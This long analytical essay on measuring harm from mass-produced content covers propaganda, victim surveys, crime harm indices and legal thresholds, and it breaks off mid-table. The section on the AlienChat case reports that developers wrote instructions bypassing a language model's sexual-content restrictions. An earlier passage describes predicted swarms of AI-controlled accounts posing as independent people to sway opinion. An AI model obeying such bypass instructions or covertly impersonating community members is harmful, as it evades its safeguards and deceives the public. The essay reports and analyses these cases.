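Delay is more dangerous when other people can find the same flaw. Anthropic currently gives developers 90 days before it makes a flaw public. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), it says that from January 2027 it will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, because a second model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw as the first. The deadlines don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed. Anthropic accepts that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers, and says it will agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings. In the queue model, that agreement limits λ only if other finders show the same restraint.

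### Volume aimed at readers

Readers have limited attention too, and a propagandist may post in bulk to use it up. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts analysed 43,757 posts from the leaked emails of a district propaganda office and estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million posts a year. The posts rarely argued with critics. Most praised the country or the Communist Party, and they came in bursts, often when officials had reason to fear protests.

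King, Pan and Roberts infer from the posts' content and timing that their purpose was to change the subject. This is a convincing account of what officials intended, but the study didn't measure whether readers were distracted. A yearly total would be a poor way to find out, because 448 million posts spread evenly come to about 1.2 million a day across a vast country, while a few thousand in one afternoon could fill a local discussion. It would be much better to measure what share of that discussion the posts make up during the burst, and how the number of people talking about the original subject changes.

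The effect of repetition on belief has better experimental support. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed participants trivia statements up to 27 times and then asked how true they seemed. Statements seemed truer the more often people had seen them, but the second viewing produced the largest increase and later ones added less and less. Measuring harm by counting repetitions would therefore greatly overstate the effect of the twentieth. The study used neutral statements in a laboratory, and repetition may have a different effect on political claims that readers already reject.

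Repetition also affects how popular an opinion seems. *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues, 2007) reports six experiments in which people thought an opinion was more widely shared when they had encountered it several times, even if the same person had expressed it each time.

Daniel Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and colleagues predict that AI will exploit this on a large scale. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026) describes groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, join communities, adapt to replies and coordinate with each other. People who see many apparently independent members agree might conclude that most of the community agrees, and then change their own views or keep quiet.

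Existing software can do each of these things separately, and the laboratory studies make the psychological part plausible, but the combined effect is a prediction. The article is a warning with policy proposals, and does not measure how far a swarm has shifted opinion in a real community. A researcher could test part of the prediction by showing people the same argument from one, five or fifty apparent users and asking them to estimate what share of the public agrees. If their estimates rise with the number of users, the number of fake accounts that pass as independent people would be a useful measure of harm, and a much better one than the number of posts.

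### Reviewing with software

An institution that receives items produced with little effort can also review them with little effort. Suppose 500 reports arrive each day, 10 of them genuine, and staff can read 50. If they pick 50 at random, they will find, on average, one genuine report a day and miss nine.

Now suppose software reads everything first and passes on 90% of the genuine reports and 8% of the others. Staff receive 9 genuine reports and about 39 others, which is just within their capacity. They miss one genuine report a day instead of nine, which still adds up to 365 a year.

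If someone sends another 500 worthless reports a day, the filter passes on about 79 worthless reports and 9 genuine ones, which overloads staff again. Staff can make the filter stricter, but they will then usually lose more genuine reports. To handle twice as many worthless reports without losing more genuine ones, the filter has to halve the share of worthless reports it passes on. Like spam filtering, this screening adds to the cost of defence even when it works.

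A filter may also make more errors on some reports than on others. One that favours fluent, well-organised writing could reject a frightened child's confused report and accept a well-written false one. At curl, Stenberg found AI tools excellent at finding bugs but still poor at judging whether a bug threatens anyone's security, which is the part that takes the maintainers' time. A filter may have the same weakness, and it would help most if it could make that judgement.

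### Delay, missed items, staff hours and lost access

An institution can measure overload from its own records. Delay is the easiest measure to start with, but the average delay for closed reports can mislead. If staff close easy reports within a day and never reach the hard ones, the average stays at a day or less however long the backlog grows. The institution should also publish the age of reports that are still open, and the rates of arrival and completion, which show whether the backlog will grow.

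The number of genuine reports missed measures the harm more directly, but staff have to look for them among the reports they rejected or never read. Suppose an office discards 10,000 reports and later checks a random sample of 300. If three turn out to be genuine, the office has probably missed about 100, with a 95% range of roughly 20 to 290. Even 20 missed reports may be alarming if each concerns a child in danger.

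Staff hours measure the burden when an institution keeps up by working harder, as curl's team did. Delays may then hardly change while other work suffers. Stenberg describes struggling to find time to develop curl between security reports, and police who have to classify huge image collections have less time to find victims. The hours counted should include work on duplicates and on items that turn out to be harmless.

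The last harm is that honest users lose access when an institution restricts a channel. It is easy to miss because the restriction can make every other figure look better. When *Clarkesworld* closed submissions, its queue stopped growing and its editors got their time back, but new writers could no longer send it their stories. An institution that closes a channel or adds a fee should compare the number of genuine submissions before and after. Curl's maintainers, for example, can count the valid reports they receive without a bounty, though they can't easily tell how many more they would have received with one.

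## Counting victims and weighing severity

When content injures particular people, the most direct measure of harm is the number of victims. If software turns one photograph of a child into a thousand sexual images overnight, the file count rises by a thousand but the victim count rises by one. An office can therefore clear its whole backlog of files and still not know how many people suffered. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline for CSAM, come across large generated sets that depict the same child, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

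Making content easier to generate can also increase the number of victims, because someone who would once have altered a picture of one classmate can now alter pictures of the whole class. A count of victims rises in this case, as a harm metric should, because more people have suffered.

### Asking people whether it happened to them

In February 2026 UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, announced that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had "disclosed" that someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year. Nobody interviewed 1.2 million children. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) explains that the study, run with INTERPOL and the child-protection network ECPAT, surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country. The researchers then scaled up each national rate, in effect as follows:

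estimated victims = share who said yes × children aged 12 to 17 × share of them who use the internet

In some of the countries, about one child in 25 said yes, or roughly 40 of the 1,000 interviewed. If such a country has 10 million children of that age and 80% of them are online, the estimate is 320,000 victims, and each yes represents 8,000 children. Sampling error alone means the figure could be anywhere from about 220,000 to 420,000.

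Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in the autumn of 2024. Among those under 18, 6% said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and 10% knew someone else it had happened to. The 6% represents only about 46 teenagers, so its margin of error is about 1.7 points. The headline of Thorn's press release, *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes* (2025), gives a higher figure than the report's 10%, probably because it covers the full sample, which includes 18- to 20-year-olds.

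The 6% and the 10% are hard to reconcile. If 6% of teenagers were victims, and they were spread evenly across friend groups and open about what happened, someone with 20 friends would have a 71% chance of knowing at least one. Victims may keep it secret or have many of the same friends, or some of the 6% may have ticked the wrong box. The share of people who know a victim is a poor estimate of the share who are victims, because a whole school can know the same victim.

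Wrong answers distort survey estimates most when the true rate is low. Rebecca Umbach, Nicola Henry and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024). In the survey, 2.2% reported being victims of deepfake pornography and 1.8% admitted victimising somebody else in this way. If one non-victim in 100 said yes by mistake, the true rate would be about 1.2%, a little over half the published one. Follow-up questions about what happened might fix this error, but a larger sample would not.

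### Whether victims have multiplied as fast as images

Some of the best evidence on this comes from *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (2026), in which Cubitt, Logos and colleagues asked 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 in Australia the same screening questions that a national study had used in 2021. Of these, 6.4% said that someone had shared sexual images of them without consent before they turned 18, compared with 7.6% in 2021, and 11.3% said that an adult had asked them for sexual talk or images online, compared with 17.7%.

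The share of victims therefore did not rise while AI image generators went from rare to ubiquitous. The comparison is rough because the two surveys recruited people differently and many of the 2026 respondents were still under 18. It also does not show that AI did no damage, since the share might have fallen further without it. But an analyst who used the 300-fold rise in AI-linked CyberTipline reports to estimate the number of victims would have expected a large increase.

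AI was involved in 26% of the image-sharing cases, or about 1.7% of everyone surveyed (some 30 people). The true share may be higher, because Cubitt and colleagues counted "I don't know" as no AI. About 1.9% of all boys and 1.5% of all girls had a case involving AI, and with fewer than 20 people behind each figure, the difference could easily be chance. Cubitt and colleagues conclude that AI-facilitated abuse disproportionately targeted boys because AI featured in 37.5% of boys' image-sharing cases and 19.7% of girls', but those are shares of cases, and girls had more cases than boys.

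Most of these victims said it had happened more than once, with a median of two times. A count of victims doesn't show this, so a survey should also report how often each person was affected.

Reports from children, by contrast, have increased. British children can use a service called Report Remove to ask for the removal of sexual images of themselves. It received 420 reports of images that the children believed were fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, so the rate more than doubled, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of the increase may come from more abuse, and some from more children knowing about the service. Internet Matters' *Digital Wellbeing Index 2026* (2026), based on a 2025 survey of over 1,000 British families, describes no significant shift in the harm that children experience online,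 though a survey of that size could miss a large change in something rare.

Changing a survey's questions can produce a trend by itself. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) found that 34% of American teenagers surveyed in late 2025 had had an "online sexual interaction" under Thorn's existing definition. Adding deepfake nudes, extortion and the sharing of nudes raised the figure to 45%. The 45% includes teenagers who willingly sent a picture of themselves and some who passed on a picture of somebody else, so it is not a count of victims. Ofcom, the British regulator, accounted for a change in questions when it compared two waves of its survey of children by first removing 27 participants who had seen only the newly added kinds of content (*Wave 2 technical report*).

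### People whom surveys miss

People can't report a fake image in a survey if they don't know it exists. Thorn makes this point about deepfakes, because the person depicted may not have taken or sent any picture. Investigators who seize an offender's files could count the different people in them, including some whom surveys miss, and a company that holds an image generator's logs could do the same.

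Other victims know but tell nobody. In the Australian survey, 35% of victims had told no other person, though some had told a chatbot. In an earlier phase of the UNICEF research, one child in three had told no one and only 3% had gone to the police or a helpline, according to Safe Online's *Evidence-Based Actions to End Online Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2024). At 3%, there are about 33 victims for every report. An anonymous survey avoids much of this problem, but some people will not disclose the abuse there either.

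Researchers also can't question everyone. The minimum age in these surveys of minors ranges from 8 to 16. Thorn recruited minors for its deepfake survey through their caregivers, who had to consent, so a child whose caregiver is the abuser is unlikely to take part. Data on the children whom NCMEC identifies as victims of AI-generated CSAM are therefore a useful supplement, since many of these children knew the offender. Many people also don't respond to surveys. Cubitt and colleagues received 1,894 responses from 39,196 invitations, and weighting by age, sex and region can't correct for victims being more or less willing than others to answer.

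### Surveys of bad experiences on platforms

A platform can ask its users what happened to them last week. In 2021 Instagram surveyed about 238,000 users this way in an internal study called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned as a consultant, described the results to a US Senate subcommittee in November 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported that among users under 16, 13% had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days, and 26% had seen hostility towards people because of their race, religion or identity.

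Béjar argued that Meta's published prevalence figures made the problem look much milder. Both kinds of figure can be right. If 0.05% of views are harmful and occur at random, someone who sees 300 posts a week has a 14% chance of seeing at least one harmful post that week. Many sexual advances also arrive in private messages, which a sample of public post views doesn't cover.

Meta called these user perception surveys, and users may indeed dislike something that breaks no rule. That is a drawback for a company deciding what to remove, but it partly helps in measuring harm because the surveys also capture the bullying that prevalence figures leave out. A bad experience can range from irritation to terror, so the surveys need a question about how bad it was.

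The Neely Social Media Index, run by the University of Southern California, asks a panel of American adults similar questions about many platforms, including whether in the past 28 days they saw or experienced something on each one that affected them negatively, or saw content they considered bad for the world. The answers let outsiders compare platforms without relying on any company's definition of a violation. Different people use different platforms, though, so a higher rate on one doesn't prove that its design is the cause.

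### Giving each offence a weight

Police statistics have a similar problem, because a total that counts a murder and a stolen bicycle as one crime each mostly measures bicycles. Lawrence Sherman, Peter Neyroud and Eleanor Neyroud proposed a remedy in *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index* (2016). It multiplies the number of offences of each kind by a standard sentence and adds up the results:

harm = sum over offences of (number of offences × days in prison at the guideline's starting point)

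The starting point is the sentence a first offender would get before a judge considers anything that makes the case better or worse. A murder counts for 5,475 days, or 15 years, and a minor theft for very few days.

Applying the English starting points for the most severe category of sexual images of children (one, three and six years) to two invented months gives:

| | Possession | Distribution | Production | All offences | Weighted harm |
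|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 200 | 20 | 2 | 222 | 272 years |
| April | 100 | 40 | 20 | 160 | 340 years |

Offences fell by 28% in April, but weighted harm rose by 25%. A police chief who looked only at the number of offences would have reported an improvement, even though ten times as many people produced such images that month.

The result depends on how sharply the weights rise with severity. With weights of 1, 1.5 and 2, March comes out worse again, at 234 against 200. An analyst should therefore try several plausible sets of weights and report whether the ranking stays the same.

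Sherman and colleagues also exclude from the main index offences found only through searches by police or shop detectives, because the number found depends on how hard somebody looks. A hotline could treat automated scans the same way, which would have kept Amazon's million flags out of the total.

### What can go wrong with the weights

Weights taken from sentencing guidelines carry over the guidelines' flaws. If an American index weighted each offense by the bottom of its recommended sentencing range, the most common CSAM possession case would count for 78 months, 32 of which come from the table that adds time for the number of images. The index would then depend on the image count again, through the weights.

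Statistics Canada's Crime Severity Index weights offences by the sentences that courts impose, not by sentencing guidelines. In the American sample of 119 comparable possession cases, the average sentence was 47 months, so the same offence would count for much less than under the guidelines. But these weights fall when judges become more lenient, even though nothing has changed for the victims.

A severity weight can also stop distinguishing between cases when nearly all of them score high. American law treats a gram of pure methamphetamine as severely as ten grams of a mixture, because purity used to indicate a high position in the supply chain. Purity seldom exceeded 50% when Congress wrote the rule in 1988. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2025), a notice of proposed amendments, it now rarely falls below 90%, and it averages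 95.2% among high-level suppliers and 93.3% among employees of drug organisations, so it hardly separates the two groups any more.

For generated content, the main objection to severity weighting is that the weighted total still grows with the number of items counted. If the unit is a file, a program that makes a hundred times as many files of every kind multiplies the total by a hundred. Weighting helps only when most of the added files are minor. Suppose there are 1,000 files with a weight of 1 and 100 with a weight of 365, and the minor ones increase to 100,000. The plain count grows 91-fold and the weighted total less than fourfold, but neither increase necessarily reflects any injury to anyone. Counting each victim once, at the weight of the worst thing done to them, removes this problem but ignores repetition. A compromise is to count each victim once per episode.

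### How people rank harmful content

Much harmful content is legal, so its severity can't be weighted by a criminal sentence. For *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (2021), Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Jialun Jiang and colleagues instead interviewed 52 participants and had them sort cards describing kinds of content. The researchers distinguished physical, emotional, relational and financial harm, and found eight considerations that affected how severe a case seemed, including intent, urgency, scale and the vulnerability of the target.

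Multiplying a post's severity rating by its views counts the audience twice if people already rated the post as worse because many would see it. Raters should judge the harm to one person, using a description that leaves out the audience.

Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries for *Understanding International Perceptions of the Severity of Harmful Content Online* (2021). In every country, perceived severity grew exponentially from the mildest content to the worst. A platform that uses ranks as weights therefore gives the worst content far too little weight. If severity doubles at each step of a ten-step ranking, the top step is 512 times as bad as the bottom one, but rank weights treat it as only ten times as bad. Ten posts at the top should then outweigh 1,000 at the bottom by about five to one. With ranks as weights, the 1,000 mild posts would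 instead outweigh the ten worst by ten to one.

The content rated near the top differed a good deal between countries, so a company that uses one set of weights worldwide applies some users' values to everyone else. The ratings also measure what people think of a kind of content rather than what it did to anyone, so they can supply s in a harm total but not q.

### From the number of victims to hardship in fraud sentencing

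American fraud sentencing has already moved partly away from counting. The guideline for economic crimes raises the offence level with the money lost and, separately, with the effect on victims. Since November 2015 the second part has worked differently, as the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 792* sets out:

| Levels added | Before | Since November 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 or more victims, or mass-marketing | The same, or substantial financial hardship to at least one victim |
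| 4 | 50 or more victims | Substantial financial hardship to 5 or more |
| 6 | 250 or more victims | Substantial financial hardship to 25 or more |

The court decides whether hardship was substantial by considering factors such as whether a victim went bankrupt, lost much of a retirement fund, postponed retirement, moved to a cheaper home or could no longer get credit. Taking $5 from each of 10,000 people used to add six levels for the victims and now adds two. Wiping out the savings of five people without using mass-marketing used to add none and now adds four.

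The Commission kept the tier for 10 victims because it still considers the number of victims a meaningful measure of harm, but it wanted more emphasis on how much each one suffered. This approach works well when messages cost almost nothing to produce. Software can find a scammer thousands more people who each lose a few dollars, but victims beyond the tenth don't raise the tier unless someone suffers hardship. The total loss still counts elsewhere in the guideline. The mass-marketing trigger is weaker because it may come to cover nearly every online fraud, just as the enhancement for using a computer came to cover nearly every CSAM case.

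Measuring only financial hardship leaves out other injuries. A scammer who fakes a kidnapping with a cloned voice may take $2,000 and leave the parents afraid to answer the phone. In December 2025 the U.S. Sentencing Commission proposed raising the offense level by two, three or four levels when a fraud or theft caused "substantial non-economic harm to one or more victims". Its examples were physical and psychological harm, emotional trauma, damage to reputation or credit rating, and invasion of privacy. The Commission asked for comment on whether this increase should be added to the increase for the number of victims.

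The Justice Department approved of including such harm, according to JD Supra's *2026 Proposed Amendments To The Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2026). The Sentencing Project (2026), which campaigns for shorter sentences, objected that the enhancement could arguably apply to most economic crimes. The objection is serious because most people who lose money to fraud are upset about it. Courts would have had to use the word "substantial" to decide which cases qualified, but the proposal listed kinds of harm without saying how much of any was enough. The hardship rule at least names events that a court can verify.

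The Commission did not adopt the proposal. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) announced its amendments on April 16, and the text it sent to Congress, *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), adjusts the fraud-loss dollar thresholds for inflation but does not add the new enhancement. Bishop (2026), in *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*, lists the proposal among the changes the Commission declined to make, and the law firm Steptoe reports that it never came to a vote. Levitt and Jett (2026) wrote in another firm's client alert, *New Sentencing Guidelines for Economic Crimes Effective November 1, 2026*, that the new guidelines shift some focus to noneconomic injury, which is true of the proposal but not of the amendments.

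### Harm without an identifiable victim

The victim count for wholly generated sexual images of children is zero, however many images exist. UNICEF argues that such material still does harm by normalising the exploitation of children, fuelling demand and making it harder for police to find children who need help. The contents page of the IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) likewise lists normalisation and "operational harm" separately from the revictimisation of real children.

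These harms need different evidence. Police can record the hours they spend searching for children who turn out not to exist. Counting the images can't establish whether they increase demand or make abuse seem normal, because that depends on how exposure affects people.

Loss of trust has no list of victims either, because it is spread thinly over everyone who has become less sure of what is real. The measures in this section can do only a little with either harm:

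| Measure | Wholly generated sexual images | Loss of trust in genuine material |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of victims | Finds nobody, since the images depict nobody | Finds nobody who can point to an incident |
| Survey of experiences | Share of people who came across the images, and how upset they were | Share of people who say they doubt genuine material |
| Crime harm index | A weight wherever making or sharing them is a crime | No weight, because no offence matches it |
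| Severity ranking | How bad people consider such images | How bad people consider the loss |

When the harms from generated images would otherwise count as zero, it is better to leave them out of the total and report next to it what is known about each, such as the hours police lost or the share of people who now dismiss genuine footage. If an analyst instead gives each image a small weight, the sum can become very large. A million images weighted at one day in prison each add up to more than 2,700 years, as much as 182 murders on the Cambridge scale.

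## Writing a harm measure into a legal threshold or penalty

A law has to turn its measure of harm into a definite result, because a court must decide whether to convict and what sentence or sum of money to impose. It can't just publish a doubtful total with a warning, as an analyst can.

Legislators often base a threshold or penalty on a count because courts can apply one easily. A prosecutor can use a server log to show that someone sent 30,000 emails, but showing that the emails hurt people means finding recipients, getting them to testify and ruling out other causes. A number also gives fair warning, since people can work out in advance whether they will exceed it, and it leaves individual judges less room to be harsh or lenient. These advantages remain when items cost almost nothing to make, but there is then much less reason to think that a high count means a serious case.

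### Thresholds on output

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the main American law on commercial email, makes it a crime to send bulk messages by certain deceptive means, such as using false header information or a computer the sender has broken into. The offense, in section 1037 of the federal criminal code, requires "multiple" messages, a term the statute defines by number (FindLaw, *Fraud and related activity in connection with electronic mail*). The maximum sentence is usually one year in prison, but it rises to three years above a second set of thresholds (statute text, GovInfo).

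| Period | Messages needed for the crime | Messages needed for the three-year maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | More than 100 | More than 2,500 |
| 30 days | More than 1,000 | More than 25,000 |
| One year | More than 10,000 | More than 250,000 |

A sender can also face the three-year maximum for causing losses of $5,000 in a year, or for obtaining that much. The volume and money tests are alternatives, but some spam would meet the volume test long before it brought in $5,000. At the response rate that Kanich and colleagues measured on the Storm botnet, 250,000 pharmacy messages would have brought in orders worth about $2, and reaching $5,000 would have taken about 640 million.

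Those researchers' relays passed on about 13 million messages a day, enough to exceed the daily threshold every 16 seconds. The thresholds separate people who write emails by hand from people who use software, but they don't separate minor spammers from major ones, because nearly every spammer has used software since before the law existed.

One defence of the message count is that it was never meant to measure harm. The crime under section 1037 is deception, so sending 250,000 honest newsletters is not an offence. The lower thresholds mainly keep trivial cases out of federal court, which is a reasonable use of a count, but that doesn't explain why the higher thresholds should triple the maximum sentence.

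Volume would be a better measure of severity if the law compared it with what the recipient can handle. Section 1037 treats 2,500 messages sent to one clinic's address in a day the same as one message sent to each of 2,500 people. The clinic may miss requests from patients among all those messages, while hardly anyone will notice a single one.

### Fixed sums for each item

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act lets people who receive certain unlawful prerecorded calls collect $500 per call without proving any loss. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus*, a jury found that ViSalus, a multi-level marketing company, had made 1,850,440 such calls. At $500 each, the damages came to $925,220,000 (U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, 2020).

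ViSalus accepted that $500 was a lawful sum for one call and challenged only the total, according to passages of the appeal ruling quoted by the law firm Severson & Werson. The trial judge upheld the award. In October 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set it aside and told the trial court to consider whether the total was severe enough to violate constitutional due process.

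The appeals court was especially concerned because the law imposed liability without fault and the plaintiffs could not quantify any actual damage, according to the law firm Venable (2022). In judging the total, courts consider factors such as the amount each plaintiff receives, how long the violations lasted, how culpable the defendant was and what courts awarded in similar cases. The judges also stressed that challenges to the size of a total award would rarely succeed, JD Supra reports. The case did not settle how large a total is too large, because a later ruling avoided the question (Klotz, 2024, *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue*).

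The number of calls was a fairly good measure of harm here because each call went to somebody's telephone, so 1.85 million calls meant close to 1.85 million intrusions. The problem was the amount awarded per call. If a call wasted half a minute of someone's time, and that time was worth $24 an hour, the loss was 20 cents and the award was 2,500 times as large.

There is a good argument for charging more than the loss. Nobody hires a lawyer over 20 cents, so without a fixed sum a company could waste $370,000 worth of other people's time, 20 cents at a time, and never face a claim. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes that fixed sums give people a way to recover money when actual damage is difficult to prove. Many callers also escape, so those who are caught have to pay for more than their own calls if the law is to deter anyone. In the simplest model of deterrence,

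sum per call = harm per call / chance that the caller has to pay

If each unlawful call causes 20 cents of harm, $500 per call is the right sum when one call in 2,500 leads to payment. If one in 100 does, the right sum is $20 per call, and ViSalus would have owed about $37 million.

A penalty can also be based on what the caller expects to gain. Someone who expects to make one cent from an extra call, and has a 1 in 100 chance of having to pay the penalty, can expect to lose money on that call if the penalty is more than $1. People who send items at almost no cost often expect to gain very little from each, so a small fixed penalty can deter them as well as a large one. A small penalty works badly against someone who sends a million items hoping that one brings in a fortune.

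American fraud sentencing has also used a fixed sum. The commentary to the guideline has counted each stolen card number as a loss of at least $500, even if nobody used it. In *United States v. Riccardi*, a postal worker stole 1,505 gift cards worth about $47,000 in total. The rule set the loss at $752,500, which added 14 offence levels instead of 6. The Sixth Circuit rejected the rule in 2021 because the guideline itself uses the word "loss", and nobody would read that word to mean at least $500 for a gift card worth about $30. The Supreme Court will decide in *Beaird* how far judges must follow the Sentencing Commission's commentary, and its decision could revive the rule.

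The rule was written for usable card numbers, but thieves can copy old lists as easily as new ones. A file of 100,000 numbers counts as a loss of at least $50 million, even if the banks cancelled most of the cards years ago. The Ninth Circuit partly addressed this problem in *United States v. Onyesoh* (2012), where it required proof that expired numbers were still usable unless that was obvious or the defendant admitted it. A drafter could generalise the idea and count only items capable of doing harm.

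### Thresholds on audience

China's highest court and highest prosecuting body issued a rule on online defamation in September 2013, and China Justice Observer's *Interpretation on Several Issues concerning the Application of Laws* (2013) lists it as still valid. Defamation is a crime in China if the circumstances are "serious", and the maximum sentence is three years. According to China Law & Practice's *Legislation roundup* (2013), circumstances are serious if internet users have "actually" clicked on or viewed the false information at least 5,000 times, or forwarded it at least 500 times.

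The rule also treats circumstances as serious, regardless of audience size, if the defamation causes mental illness, self-harm or suicide in the victim or a close relative, or if the author has received an administrative punishment for defamation in the previous two years (China Daily, 2015).

A Beijing court applied the forwarding test in 2014, when it convicted the blogger Qin Zhihui of defaming a television host and others. Human Rights Watch (2013) had called the thresholds low, and Amnesty International, in *Judicial Authorities Interpret Law to Lend Support to Government Crackdown*, said they appeared arbitrary and open to abuse. Both organisations were mainly worried about the government jailing people for what they say online, a concern that higher thresholds would only partly address.

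The clear advantage of an audience threshold over an output threshold is that 100,000 unread posts don't reach it. But it lets other people decide whether the author has committed a crime. If 400 people forward a false accusation, anyone who wants the author in prison, including the person accused, can use 100 automated accounts to reach the threshold of 500. The word "actually" gives a court some basis for excluding automated views, but the court then depends on the platform to identify them. Software accounted for most plays of AI-generated music on Deezer, so excluding automated views could greatly reduce the count.

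Someone could also try to stay below the threshold by having software write 100 versions of the same accusation, hoping that none of them gets 5,000 views. Another article of the Chinese rule addresses this by counting the total views of everything defamatory that a person has posted within a year and not yet been punished for. Any threshold on content that software can vary needs a similar provision.

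### Sampling a chatbot's conversations

In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted two developers of AlienChat, a Chinese AI companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had written instructions that bypassed the restrictions on sexual content in a language model made outside China. The app had 116,000 registered users, including 24,000 who paid, and had collected 3.63 million yuan in fees.

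The police took a sample of the conversations because nobody could read them all. *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 扬子晚报, reports that examiners looked at 12,495 chat segments from 150 randomly chosen paying users. They classed 3,618 segments (29%) as obscene, and these came from 141 of the users (94%).

Allowing for sampling error, the 94% share of paying users with at least one obscene segment could be between about 89% and 97%, or 21,000 to 23,000 people. The 29% figure is less precise than a sample of 12,495 segments would suggest, because segments from the same person tend to be alike. Neither figure covers the 92,000 registered users who didn't pay. The average user in the sample had 83 segments, so the 94% includes people with a single obscene exchange among dozens of harmless ones.

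According to *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026), the trial court accepted that private one-to-one chats don't spread material in the usual sense. It still found serious social harm, because the quantity of material, the number of members and the income were all far above the threshold for a crime. Prosecutors had charged the developers with disseminating obscene material, but the court convicted them of producing it instead. On December 3, 2026, the appeal court added dissemination to the conviction, even though each reply went to only one user. *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (刘, 2026) reports that ruling and says the sentences stayed at four years and 18 months.

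*Interpretation of Some Questions on Concretely Applicable Law in Handling Criminal Cases* (2004, English translation by DigiChina) sets China's criminal thresholds for obscene material. A person acting for profit commits a crime by reaching any one of several thresholds, including 200 images, articles or messages, 10,000 clicks, 200 registered members, or 10,000 yuan of income. Under the criminal code, the prison term is up to three years for the basic crime, three to ten years if the circumstances are "grave" (five times a threshold), and ten years to life if they are "especially grave" (25 times).

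Two more cases from 2026 show how much the choice of limit matters. In Yuyao, six people ran a service that generated over 370,000 still images for its users. The legal newspaper 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) reports that examiners checked a random 12,500 and found more than 9,000 obscene. In Jinhua, seven people sold more than 130,000 generated images of cartoon characters in packs costing a few yuan each. Prosecutors there traced each seller's payments and used the money as the basis for conviction and sentence, according to the magazine 中国新闻周刊's *确认了：系淫秽物品！陈某（00后）等7人获刑* (2026).

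| Case | Obscene items, as a multiple of the limit | Income, as a multiple of the limit | Prison sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlienChat | 18 (sample only) | 363 | 4 years; 18 months |
| Yuyao | At least 45 (sample only) | 17 | 3 years 1 month to 3 years 10 months |
| Jinhua (average per seller) | 93 | 2.3 | 8 months to 2 years, all suspended |

In each case the two measures point to different prison terms, and the main sentences fit the shorter one. The average Jinhua seller would have faced at least ten years based on the number of images, but no more than three based on income. The results suggest that the courts were unwilling to sentence by the measure that gave the longer term, though three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Chinese judges also reduce sentences for other reasons, such as a confession.

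Zhu Zhanglin, the judge in the Yuyao case, argued that courts should consider how far the material spread and what harm it did, treat private exchanges differently from public posting, and discount quantities that are high only because AI produces images in bulk. China's top judicial bodies gave similar advice in 2017 about obscene files in cloud storage, where one link can give access to thousands of files. They told courts to consider factors besides quantity, such as how widely the files spread, how much the seller earned and whether minors were involved.

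### A share of the whole harm

In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court had to decide how much one person owed for an injury to which thousands had contributed. Doyle Paroline had pleaded guilty to possessing CSAM, including two images of a woman the courts called Amy. Her uncle had abused her as a child, and the images had circulated widely ever since. She sought nearly $3.4 million for lost income and treatment costs.

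The trial court awarded her nothing from Paroline, because prosecutors couldn't show which part of the loss he had caused. An appeals court made him responsible for all of it. The Supreme Court rejected both answers by five votes to four and held that he owed an amount reflecting his relative role in causing her losses. Judges were to start from the victim's total loss and consider, among other things, how many other offenders had contributed to it or were likely to, whether the defendant had shared the images, and how many images of the victim he had. The Court refused to turn these factors into a formula.

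This rule starts from a person's injury, so extra files don't raise the total that offenders owe together. Its weakness is that each offender's share depends on how many others there are, which nobody knows. If a loss of $3.4 million is split equally, each offender owes $3,400 when there are 1,000 of them but only $68 when there are 50,000. A defendant therefore owes less as the images spread to more people, even though the victim is worse off. Chief Justice John Roberts argued in dissent that the evidence gave judges no way to work out one offender's share, and that the law as written left Amy with nothing.

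Congress responded in 2018 with a law named partly after Amy. Judges still set each offender's share by relative role, but a person convicted of possessing or distributing such images now owes each victim at least $3,000. The victim can't collect more than the full loss. If each offender paid the minimum, it would take about 1,130 of them to cover $3.4 million.

The $3,000 is a fixed sum, like the $500 for a robocall, but it applies per victim instead of per item. An offender with one picture of a child faces the same minimum as an offender with 1,000 pictures of that child. With a minimum, the judge also doesn't have to estimate the number of other offenders before awarding anything.

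### One injury under each rule

Suppose a person uses software to write 100,000 posts in a day, all falsely accusing a former colleague of theft. Ten people see one post each. One of the ten is the colleague, who has a breakdown and loses $80,000 to lost wages and medical bills. Now suppose the person writes just one post, by hand, and the same ten people see it with the same result.

None of the American laws above covers such posts, but the comparison shows how each kind of rule would treat them:

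| Rule | 100,000 generated posts | One handwritten post |
|---|---|---|
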